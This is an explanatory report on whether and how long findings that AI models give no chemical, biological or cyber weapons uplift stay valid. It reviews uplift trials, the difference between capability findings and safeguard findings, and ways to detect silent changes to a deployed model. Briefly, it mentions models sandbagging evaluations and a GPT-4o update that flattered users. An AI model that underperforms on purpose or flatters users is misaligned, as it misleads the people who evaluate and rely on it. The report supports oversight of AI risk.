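# How long a finding that an AI model gives no weapons uplift stays valid

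## What does a finding of no uplift say, and what does it depend on?

AI companies and some governments test the most capable AI models to see whether they could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. A model may be dangerous even if it provides only public information, because it can save an unskilled person the time, training and judgement needed to turn that scattered information into a workable plan. Testers therefore try to measure how much further people get with the model than without it, a difference they call uplift. If the uplift is below a threshold they set in advance, they can record a no-uplift finding. Companies use these findings to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. A state could also use them to show other states that it is keeping a promise not to let AI help people make weapons.

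Such a promise would go beyond present international law. As of early December 2026, no treaty appears to address AI help for weapon-makers specifically, and the binding rules are older and more general. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid states to help others acquire those weapons, and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 forbids them to support non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological arms. It is debatable whether those duties cover a private company's chatbot, and none of the three texts contains a test for it. The biological convention covers 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Some regional and state law binds companies. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's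 frontier AI act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The United States and China have also made political commitments. In September 2026 they agreed to hold an AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by the US Treasury secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment, as reported, includes a rule on weapons assistance. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is still only a proposal, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put to the Security Council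 on 23 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had already dismissed calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality", while Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures under the existing convention to cover AI-enabled risks.

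### Measuring the difference

Uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the comparator)

Success means completing a stated harmful task or, in practice, a safe substitute for one. The comparator is whatever the testers assume the actor would have without the model, most often an internet search engine.

Suppose 400 people with little relevant training attempt a stand-in task. Half of them have only a search engine, and 8 of those 200 succeed (4%). The other half have the search engine and the model, and 14 of 200 succeed (7%). The measured uplift is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +8 points. If the threshold was 10 points, the testers can record a no-uplift finding because the whole interval is below it, but the same results would not support that finding if the threshold was 5 points.

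The margin of error matters more than the measured uplift. If the testers had recruited only 20 people for each group and seen one success in each, the measured uplift would be zero, but a true uplift above 10 percentage points would still be quite possible. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that testers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. The paper argues that missing a dangerous model is far worse than raising a false alarm.

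Current practice does not always follow that advice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest studies of this kind so far, tested a pre-release model at Amazon in all four weapons domains. The 527 participants, all non-experts, wrote attack plans, which specialists graded without knowing who had used the model. The study counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons and came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised one. Only the radiological domain met this standard, though in the chemical domain the operational side of revised plans came close. With 35 to 49 people per group in each domain, a rule like this puts the burden of proof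 on whoever suspects uplift. A state that offers a finding of no uplift as evidence of compliance is making a stronger claim, that uplift is below a certain level, and it needs the equivalence test to support that claim.

The same study shows that a skilled model doesn't necessarily provide uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the sampled chemical cases, but the study found no material uplift there over what people managed with a search engine.

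Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio to a difference. They divide performance with the model by performance without it, which gives 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, in the example above. The choice of measure can decide the outcome. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, the difference is only half a percentage point, but the ratio is 6, which is above the ratio of 5 that they give as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. Ratios are useful for detecting large relative changes in rare events. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself. A difference converts directly into harm, since half a percentage point across 2,000 attempts means ten more successes. An agreement can use either measure, provided the threshold is in the same unit.

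Two governments could each report "no uplift" and mean different things, because the term has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI institute looks at help for bad actors, and OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvement from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and derives its measure from an explicit account of the threat.

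### The seven things a finding is tied to

A usable record of a finding must specify seven things. The table lists them for the invented trial above. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps.

| Element | In the example | A change that could reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tested configuration | One model version with web search, a fixed computing budget, no scaffold, refusals switched off | Further training, a scaffold or a larger budget |
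| Actor | Novices working alone | A specialist, or a team, short of just the one skill that the model supplies |
| Task | A written plan | A different stage of the work |
| Comparator | A search engine | A poorer or better set of tools without the model |
| Elicitation effort | A short lesson in using the model | Practised users with many attempts |
| Threshold | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
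| Date | The month of the trial | The same trial a year later, with more experienced users |

Published work supplies examples for several of these rows. For the actor, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder on which each actor starts with some rungs in place. A novice who gets an explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still lacks centrifuges and fissile material, while a state that already has scientists and industrial plant may lack only the explanation. Gupta and colleagues admitted only people with modest schooling in the relevant science and no completed degree in it, so their results don't show what the model does for a professional.

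Whether a model gives uplift can depend on the task, even when the actor stays the same. CSIS reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet, while a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory found no significant effect on completing several stages of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial of this kind, found that the model helped with one of the individual steps, and that so few people finished in either group that the null result is weak evidence.

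Elicitation is probably the element testers most easily get wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, but the models working by themselves often scored higher than the novices they were assisting, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. A trial of unpractised users will understate what people can get from a model as they practise. The result also depends on when the study was run, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection and only 11% of participants ever used it.

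Vaccaro and colleagues name several parts of the configuration among the factors most likely to amplify harmful capability: scaffolds, extra computing time while the model answers, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow subject) and repeated use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns much of this into a checklist for companies' reports on chemical and biological tests. A report should state the exact model version, the active protections, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, what the comparison was, and which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. According to Gupta and colleagues, no company report has met the whole standard. Someone checking whether an old finding still holds will often lack the necessary facts.

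Many findings involve no trial with human participants. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of industry practice by an association of AI developers, describes cheaper alternatives. A developer may show that a new model scores below an older one it had already judged safe, or that the model lacks a skill which experts regard as the bottleneck for an attacker. A finding based on comparison with an older model depends on the finding about that older model, and lapses when the earlier one does. A bottleneck argument fails if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck or if attackers find another way around it.

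### What a model can do and what users can get

Model safeguards are the refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and access limits that restrict what users get from a model. A capability finding is that the model gives the actor little help even without these safeguards. A safeguard finding is that the model might help a good deal, but the safeguards prevent users from getting that help.

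If someone discovers a way to bypass the classifiers, the safeguard finding immediately becomes invalid, but a capability finding about the same model still holds, because the model can't do much for the people who get through. Where no capability finding exists, a single bypass gives access to everything the model can do. So does theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief can run the model without its outer protections.

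Developers of leading models can increasingly offer only safeguard findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI released them on the argument that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger, which its *Preparedness Framework* requires before a model at that level can be released. A developer can also reach a verdict between uplift and no uplift. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. This does not prove uplift, but a state could not present it as a no-uplift finding.

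In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Users do not always need to trick the safeguards to get such information. *Trump-Xi Summit*, by a biosecurity expert at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The research in that case had a plausible peaceful use, and the classifiers did not block the model's answers.

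Test reports often do not show whether a model is unable to answer or refuses to. When Zhang and colleagues ran models alone on one set of virology tasks, they scored every refusal as zero, the same score as for a model that could not answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model with its safeguards on can make it appear less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses them. The most reassuring result in the Amazon study has the same problem. After the radiological result, the company changed the model's training and updated its content filter, and the model scored below the thresholds on the retest. Gupta and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model lost the ability or the filter now hides it.

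### Expired findings and mistaken ones

When a cleared model is later found to give uplift, the earlier finding may have been correct but gone out of date, or it may have been wrong from the start. Investigators can check which if a copy of the model was preserved. They restore the tested configuration, give the same kind of actor only the tools and comparator that existed on the original date, and test again more carefully. If uplift now exceeds the threshold, the original finding was wrong, perhaps because the sample was too small, the testers made too little effort to draw out the model's capabilities, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). If the uplift appears only with a scaffold written a year later, the finding was correct when it was made but has since expired.

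Some findings are hard to classify as either expired or mistaken. Suppose a way of prompting the model would have worked from the start, but nobody thought of it for eight months. A finding worded as "no user can obtain material help" was false all along, while one worded as "testers with 200 hours of effort obtained none" remains true but is no longer much use to anyone. The careful wording keeps the testers' report accurate but does less to protect the public. The distinction also matters in practice, because an expired finding was safe to rely on up to some date, whereas a mistaken one never was and casts doubt on every other model that the same people cleared by the same method.

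People might stop relying on a finding of no uplift for four reasons. The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights, may change the model by training it further or altering its settings. Better tools, scaffolds and elicitation may draw more out of an unchanged model. The comparator may change as search engines and rival models improve or disappear, until the original comparison no longer matches an actor's real options. Finally, someone may discover that the test was flawed from the start, for instance because the model had seen the questions during training.

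## What have uplift studies found, and how soon did newer models overtake them?

The first controlled trials found no significant advantage for people who used an AI model to plan a biological attack. The largest laboratory trial found none either, although novices with models do far better than novices without them on hard biology problems at a computer. Nearly all of these results came out when successors to the tested models were already in use.

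### Trials of the 2023 and 2024 models

RAND published one of the first controlled trials in January 2024. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Specialists then rated how viable the plans were and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). OpenAI published a trial the same month with 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024 and also found no significant uplift, according to a list of earlier trials in a study by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon.

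Fifteen teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. RAND's teams also used the public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of 2023. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by giving some of its participants a research version with fewer restrictions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the controlled studies of this period as providing limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do online.

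RAND soon published a very different view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The paper based this on examples of models' guidance and did not compare people who had a model with people who did not. It therefore doesn't overturn the 2024 measurement, but it shows that some RAND researchers gave that measurement little weight a year later.

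### Laboratory trials

Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail to carry out a written plan, so researchers began to test practical skill directly. The first trials were very small. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, a gap at least this big in o1's favour would turn up about one time in four even if the model made no difference. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

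The first trial large enough to be informative ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. This is the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. Active Site, a research non-profit, summarises it for general readers in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the full results are in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial mainly tested capability.

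Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, with a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Everyone had taken a four-hour lesson in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. The organisers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Four people in that group later admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

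The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A confidence interval for the difference follows from these counts:

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 ≈ −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 3.8 points

95% confidence interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ −9 to +6 points

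This formula is only approximate when successes are so rare. Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives about −10 to +7 points.

"No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero. The interval in this trial also includes a gain of six percentage points, which would nearly double the novices' success rate from 6.6% to 12.7%. The Active Site result would support a no-uplift finding at a threshold of 10 points but not at one of 5. As a ratio, the interval is 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold increase in success is very unlikely, but the trial cannot exclude a doubling. The researchers had planned a superiority trial, which is designed to detect a gain rather than to show that any gain is below a limit.

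Before the trial, they had also expected many more people to succeed, assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. Ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points would require an interval for the gain that stays below 5 points. If about 6% succeed unaided and the model adds nothing, an 80% chance of getting such an interval would take roughly 350 participants per group, more than four times as many as in the Active Site trial. Even at its smaller size, that trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's article for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

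The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was on the easiest of the three core tasks, which 69% of the model group completed, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (80% compared with 63%). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, more people in the model group than in the internet group reached 21 of them. In a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks, the model group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times that of the internet group, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker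 evidence than the main comparison, but it gives a better estimate of the size of the effect. A state that presented this trial as evidence of "no uplift" would be leaving out these signs of a benefit.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

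### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group was made up of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcome.

| | Complete the core tasks with the internet alone | Complete them with models as well |
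|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected the models to help, and the typical forecaster expected a gain of about 15 points. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the superforecasters. This ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

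Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some forecasters therefore used a result about mid-2025 models to revise their estimate for a year when few people will still be using those models. The forecasters allowed for only a little progress, with a median forecast that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without.

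### Problems on a computer, and trials with experts

The study by Zhang and colleagues used models about as old as those in Active Site's study and found a large effect. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, all at a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered many questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single longer task under one of those two conditions.

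The reported figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, where odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Accuracy was about 5% in the internet group and just over 17% in the group with models, or between three and four times as high. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, novices without them 10%, and experts without them 31%.

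One of the eight sets showed no benefit, with people who used models scoring 53% and the others 58%. The organisers had given everyone the research paper behind that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which is a large part of how a model helps a novice. Their explanation remains a guess, because some models also refused parts of the task and the instructions to participants left out a required section.

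Anthropic's own trials also point towards uplift. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial with eight to ten people per group, in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores to 2.53 times those of the control group and Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.70 times. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants as novices and the task as planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic later ran trials with PhD-level biologists and reported them in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In late 2025, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as experts with only the internet. In a 33-person trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without. The difference was significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

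The tasks and the participants changed each time, so the falling ratios (2.53, 1.97 and about 1.7) can't be used to rank the models or to show that they were getting less helpful. Experts also start from a higher score than novices, which leaves less room for a large ratio. The trials with experts do show that a finding about novices can't be extended to people with training.

### Evidence published since May 2026

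The Amazon trial appeared in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues warn that its scoring rules and thresholds will probably need recalibration as models improve. They describe the tested model only as a pre-release frontier model, so outsiders cannot check whether it or a later version is the one now on sale.

In November the US company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The report supports this rating with automated biology tests but acknowledges that the knowledge tests among them do not directly assess how much a model improves a user's experimental work. Even if the rating is right, it does not show how much more Beam or comparable models help a user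 than a search engine does.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence on novices is still about models from the summer of 2025.

### How quickly the models moved on

Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, according to METR. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 on the 28th of the 39 session days and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. The result therefore mostly reflects older models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Analysis and writing took another six months. Other trials had similar delays.

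| Trial | Main models tested | Results published | Newer models already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 15 teams | Models from summer 2023 | January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | o1 | December 2025 | o3, GPT-5 |
| Active Site | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 models | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

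By the time these trials were published, they no longer covered the most capable models. The co-author who wrote for METR argues that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, which is too little time for a thorough trial. The co-author would like trials to be run separately from releases, about twice a year.

The release of a newer model does not by itself show that repeating the study would give a different result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a re-examination of the Active Site records by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND, provides better evidence. Many readers had taken the 2025 result to mean that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up only by doing, and that no chatbot can supply it. To check this, Rodriguez and colleagues looked at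 one of the core tasks, in which participants first had to choose materials, a step they could complete entirely at a computer.

The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had made choices that could have worked, not the 56 counted in the original analysis. Many had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people went on to succeed, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had seemed to confirm that the hands-on work was the obstacle. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle poorly worded questions better.

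This is strong evidence that the 2025 result should not be applied to 2026 models, but it does not show how large the uplift would be today. Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway, and better advice on one task would not necessarily get many more novices through all three. But it weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that novices lacked practical skill and that this would remain an obstacle however good the models became. It also makes the forecast of a 7% success rate in 2026 look low.

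Models that anyone can download now appear to do better on the human pathogen test than the leading commercial models of mid-2025. The models that Zhang and colleagues ran alone averaged 41%. Reflection AI gave a July 2026 release of the test to 13 open-weight models, which scored between 48% and 61%, with Beam the highest. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions may differ. The Active Site trial is a reason not to treat such scores as a direct measure of laboratory success, but the scores are a good reason to run the trial again.

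### When developers changed their conclusions

Companies that build the models act without waiting for published trials. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in 2024. In May 2025, about 14 months after releasing that model, it decided it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, though it did not claim that the model had definitely done so. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues name the uplift in Anthropic's small novice trial as one factor in that decision.

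OpenAI went through much the same change. Its January 2024 trial found at most a mild effect from GPT-4. By June 2025, according to its statement on Astra, its models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology, and it set out plans for stronger safeguards. The next month it applied the High-level safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. By 2026 it was treating the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in biology.

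The company did not find in any of these cases that its conclusion about an earlier model was wrong. Claude 3 may still give no significant uplift. A finding about one model can remain true but become nearly irrelevant to a state's promise, because anyone looking for help will use the newer model. A promise that covers all the models in a country needs a new finding for each important release, even if the old findings still hold.

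The cyber case shows how fast a developer's judgement can now change. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a newer model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests that were a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to the model's training and testing.

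An uplift trial would not have settled the question, because OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do largely by itself. A model meets one part of the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Developers can test what a model does by itself in days, without recruiting volunteers. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

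## How can anyone tell that a tested model has been changed?

A no-uplift finding applies to the tested configuration, but the company can change the product people use while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of launch. Each involved new training, so a test of "GPT-4o" in the first month examined a different model from the one people were using in the twelfth. When a company does not announce an update, outsiders have to discover it themselves.

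### What can change behind one name

The weights change whenever the developer trains the model further. A company can also store each weight less precisely (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes less capable. Or it can leave the weights alone and edit the system instructions, the text it places before every conversation. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had its system instructions altered in three incidents in 2025. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the company behind Grok blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

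A model can also behave differently because of changes outside its weights. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a shorter default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers brief. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the instruction. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic promises developers that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it kept that promise here because it changed only the product built around the model. An inspector who checked only the model ID would therefore have missed all three changes.

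A product may also pass some requests to a different model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, and sends many questions about offensive hacking and dual-use biology to a weaker Opus model. It tells users when this happens, but at first it also altered answers without notice when it suspected someone of using them to train a rival model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the company apologised after researchers objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering under the Fable 5 name. At OpenAI, extra checks on cyber and biology requests depend partly on recent activity in the user's account, so two people who ask the same question on the same day can get different treatment.

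Some changes are accidental. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, and they went undetected for weeks.

Further training or longer reasoning can undermine a capability finding, while a looser classifier threatens only a safeguard finding.

### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2025

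In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2% in March and 8% in June. The study showed how much a model could change in three months, but it did not detect an unannounced update, because OpenAI offered both versions openly under separate dates.

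A falling score can also mislead. The June GPT-4 had stopped working through the prime-number problems step by step and called nearly every number composite, which was correct half the time because half of them were. In programming, the share of answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and once Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of its answers passed. An inspector relying on the automatic score would have concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming when it had become better. This kind of error is dangerous with a no-uplift finding, because an inspector could keep relying on the finding after the model had become more capable.

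OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It began restoring the previous version three days after the launch.

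People noticed the flattery quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Few users ask for help with weapons, so an increase in that help could go on much longer before anyone complained. OpenAI says it tests "potentially frontier models" for biological and cyber risks, which leaves it unclear whether it would run those tests on an update to a model's personality.

### Asking the same questions again

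The simplest way to look for a change is to rerun a benchmark and compare the scores. This needs only the access that any customer has, plus a record of the first result, but it takes a lot of questions. Suppose a model scored 50% when it was cleared. An inspector wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true score has fallen to 45%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions for each version is

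n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.842 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,565

or about 1,570. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the 0.842 sets the 80% power, and 0.475 is the average of the two scores. A rise from 50% to 55%, which ought to worry the inspector more, takes the same number. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many questions, roughly 6,280. With only 100 questions per version, the inspector would notice the five-point change about one time in ten.

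Those figures assume that each version gets a different set of questions. Fewer are needed if both versions answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 10% of all the questions change from right to wrong in the new version and 5% change from wrong to right, about 470 questions are enough.

An unchanged model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on an opinion survey, and between runs 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance.

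A large shift between two runs still needs checking for causes other than a change in the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results for ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025 under the same API name (an API lets other software use a model). In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy, as positive. By October the ratio had reversed. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark project, so a difference in method might have caused the reversal. But GPT-4o's results barely changed between the same two sets of tests, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the likelier explanation.

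### Comparing outputs directly

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares the whole text of a model's answers, whereas a benchmark records only whether each answer was right. The tester takes about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia passages, and collects around ten completions of each from the original model and ten from the service being checked. A program then counts how often two completions of the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If both sets come from the same model, completions from different sets should match about as often as completions within one set. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the completions between the two sets many times and recalculate the gap each time.

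In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77%. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, but was much less reliable at detecting the mildest compression. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A closed model has no public weights to compare against, so the inspector must save a set of its outputs at the time of the original test.

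Later methods are far cheaper. Log probability tracking uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some providers return on request. The tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and checks whether the average probabilities have changed. This can detect a single step of further training. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply. Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 were real. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

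Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They search for "border inputs", prompts on which two candidates for the next token are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so an answer that used to alternate between two words settles on one. They checked 53 services over 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider had redirected customers to a different model, which its public log confirmed.

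The table compares the four methods on deliberately altered small models. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The border-input result comes from a later experiment with more models, so the comparison is approximate.

| Method | Access needed | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
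| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | Ordinary | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Ordinary | 0.67 | $146 |
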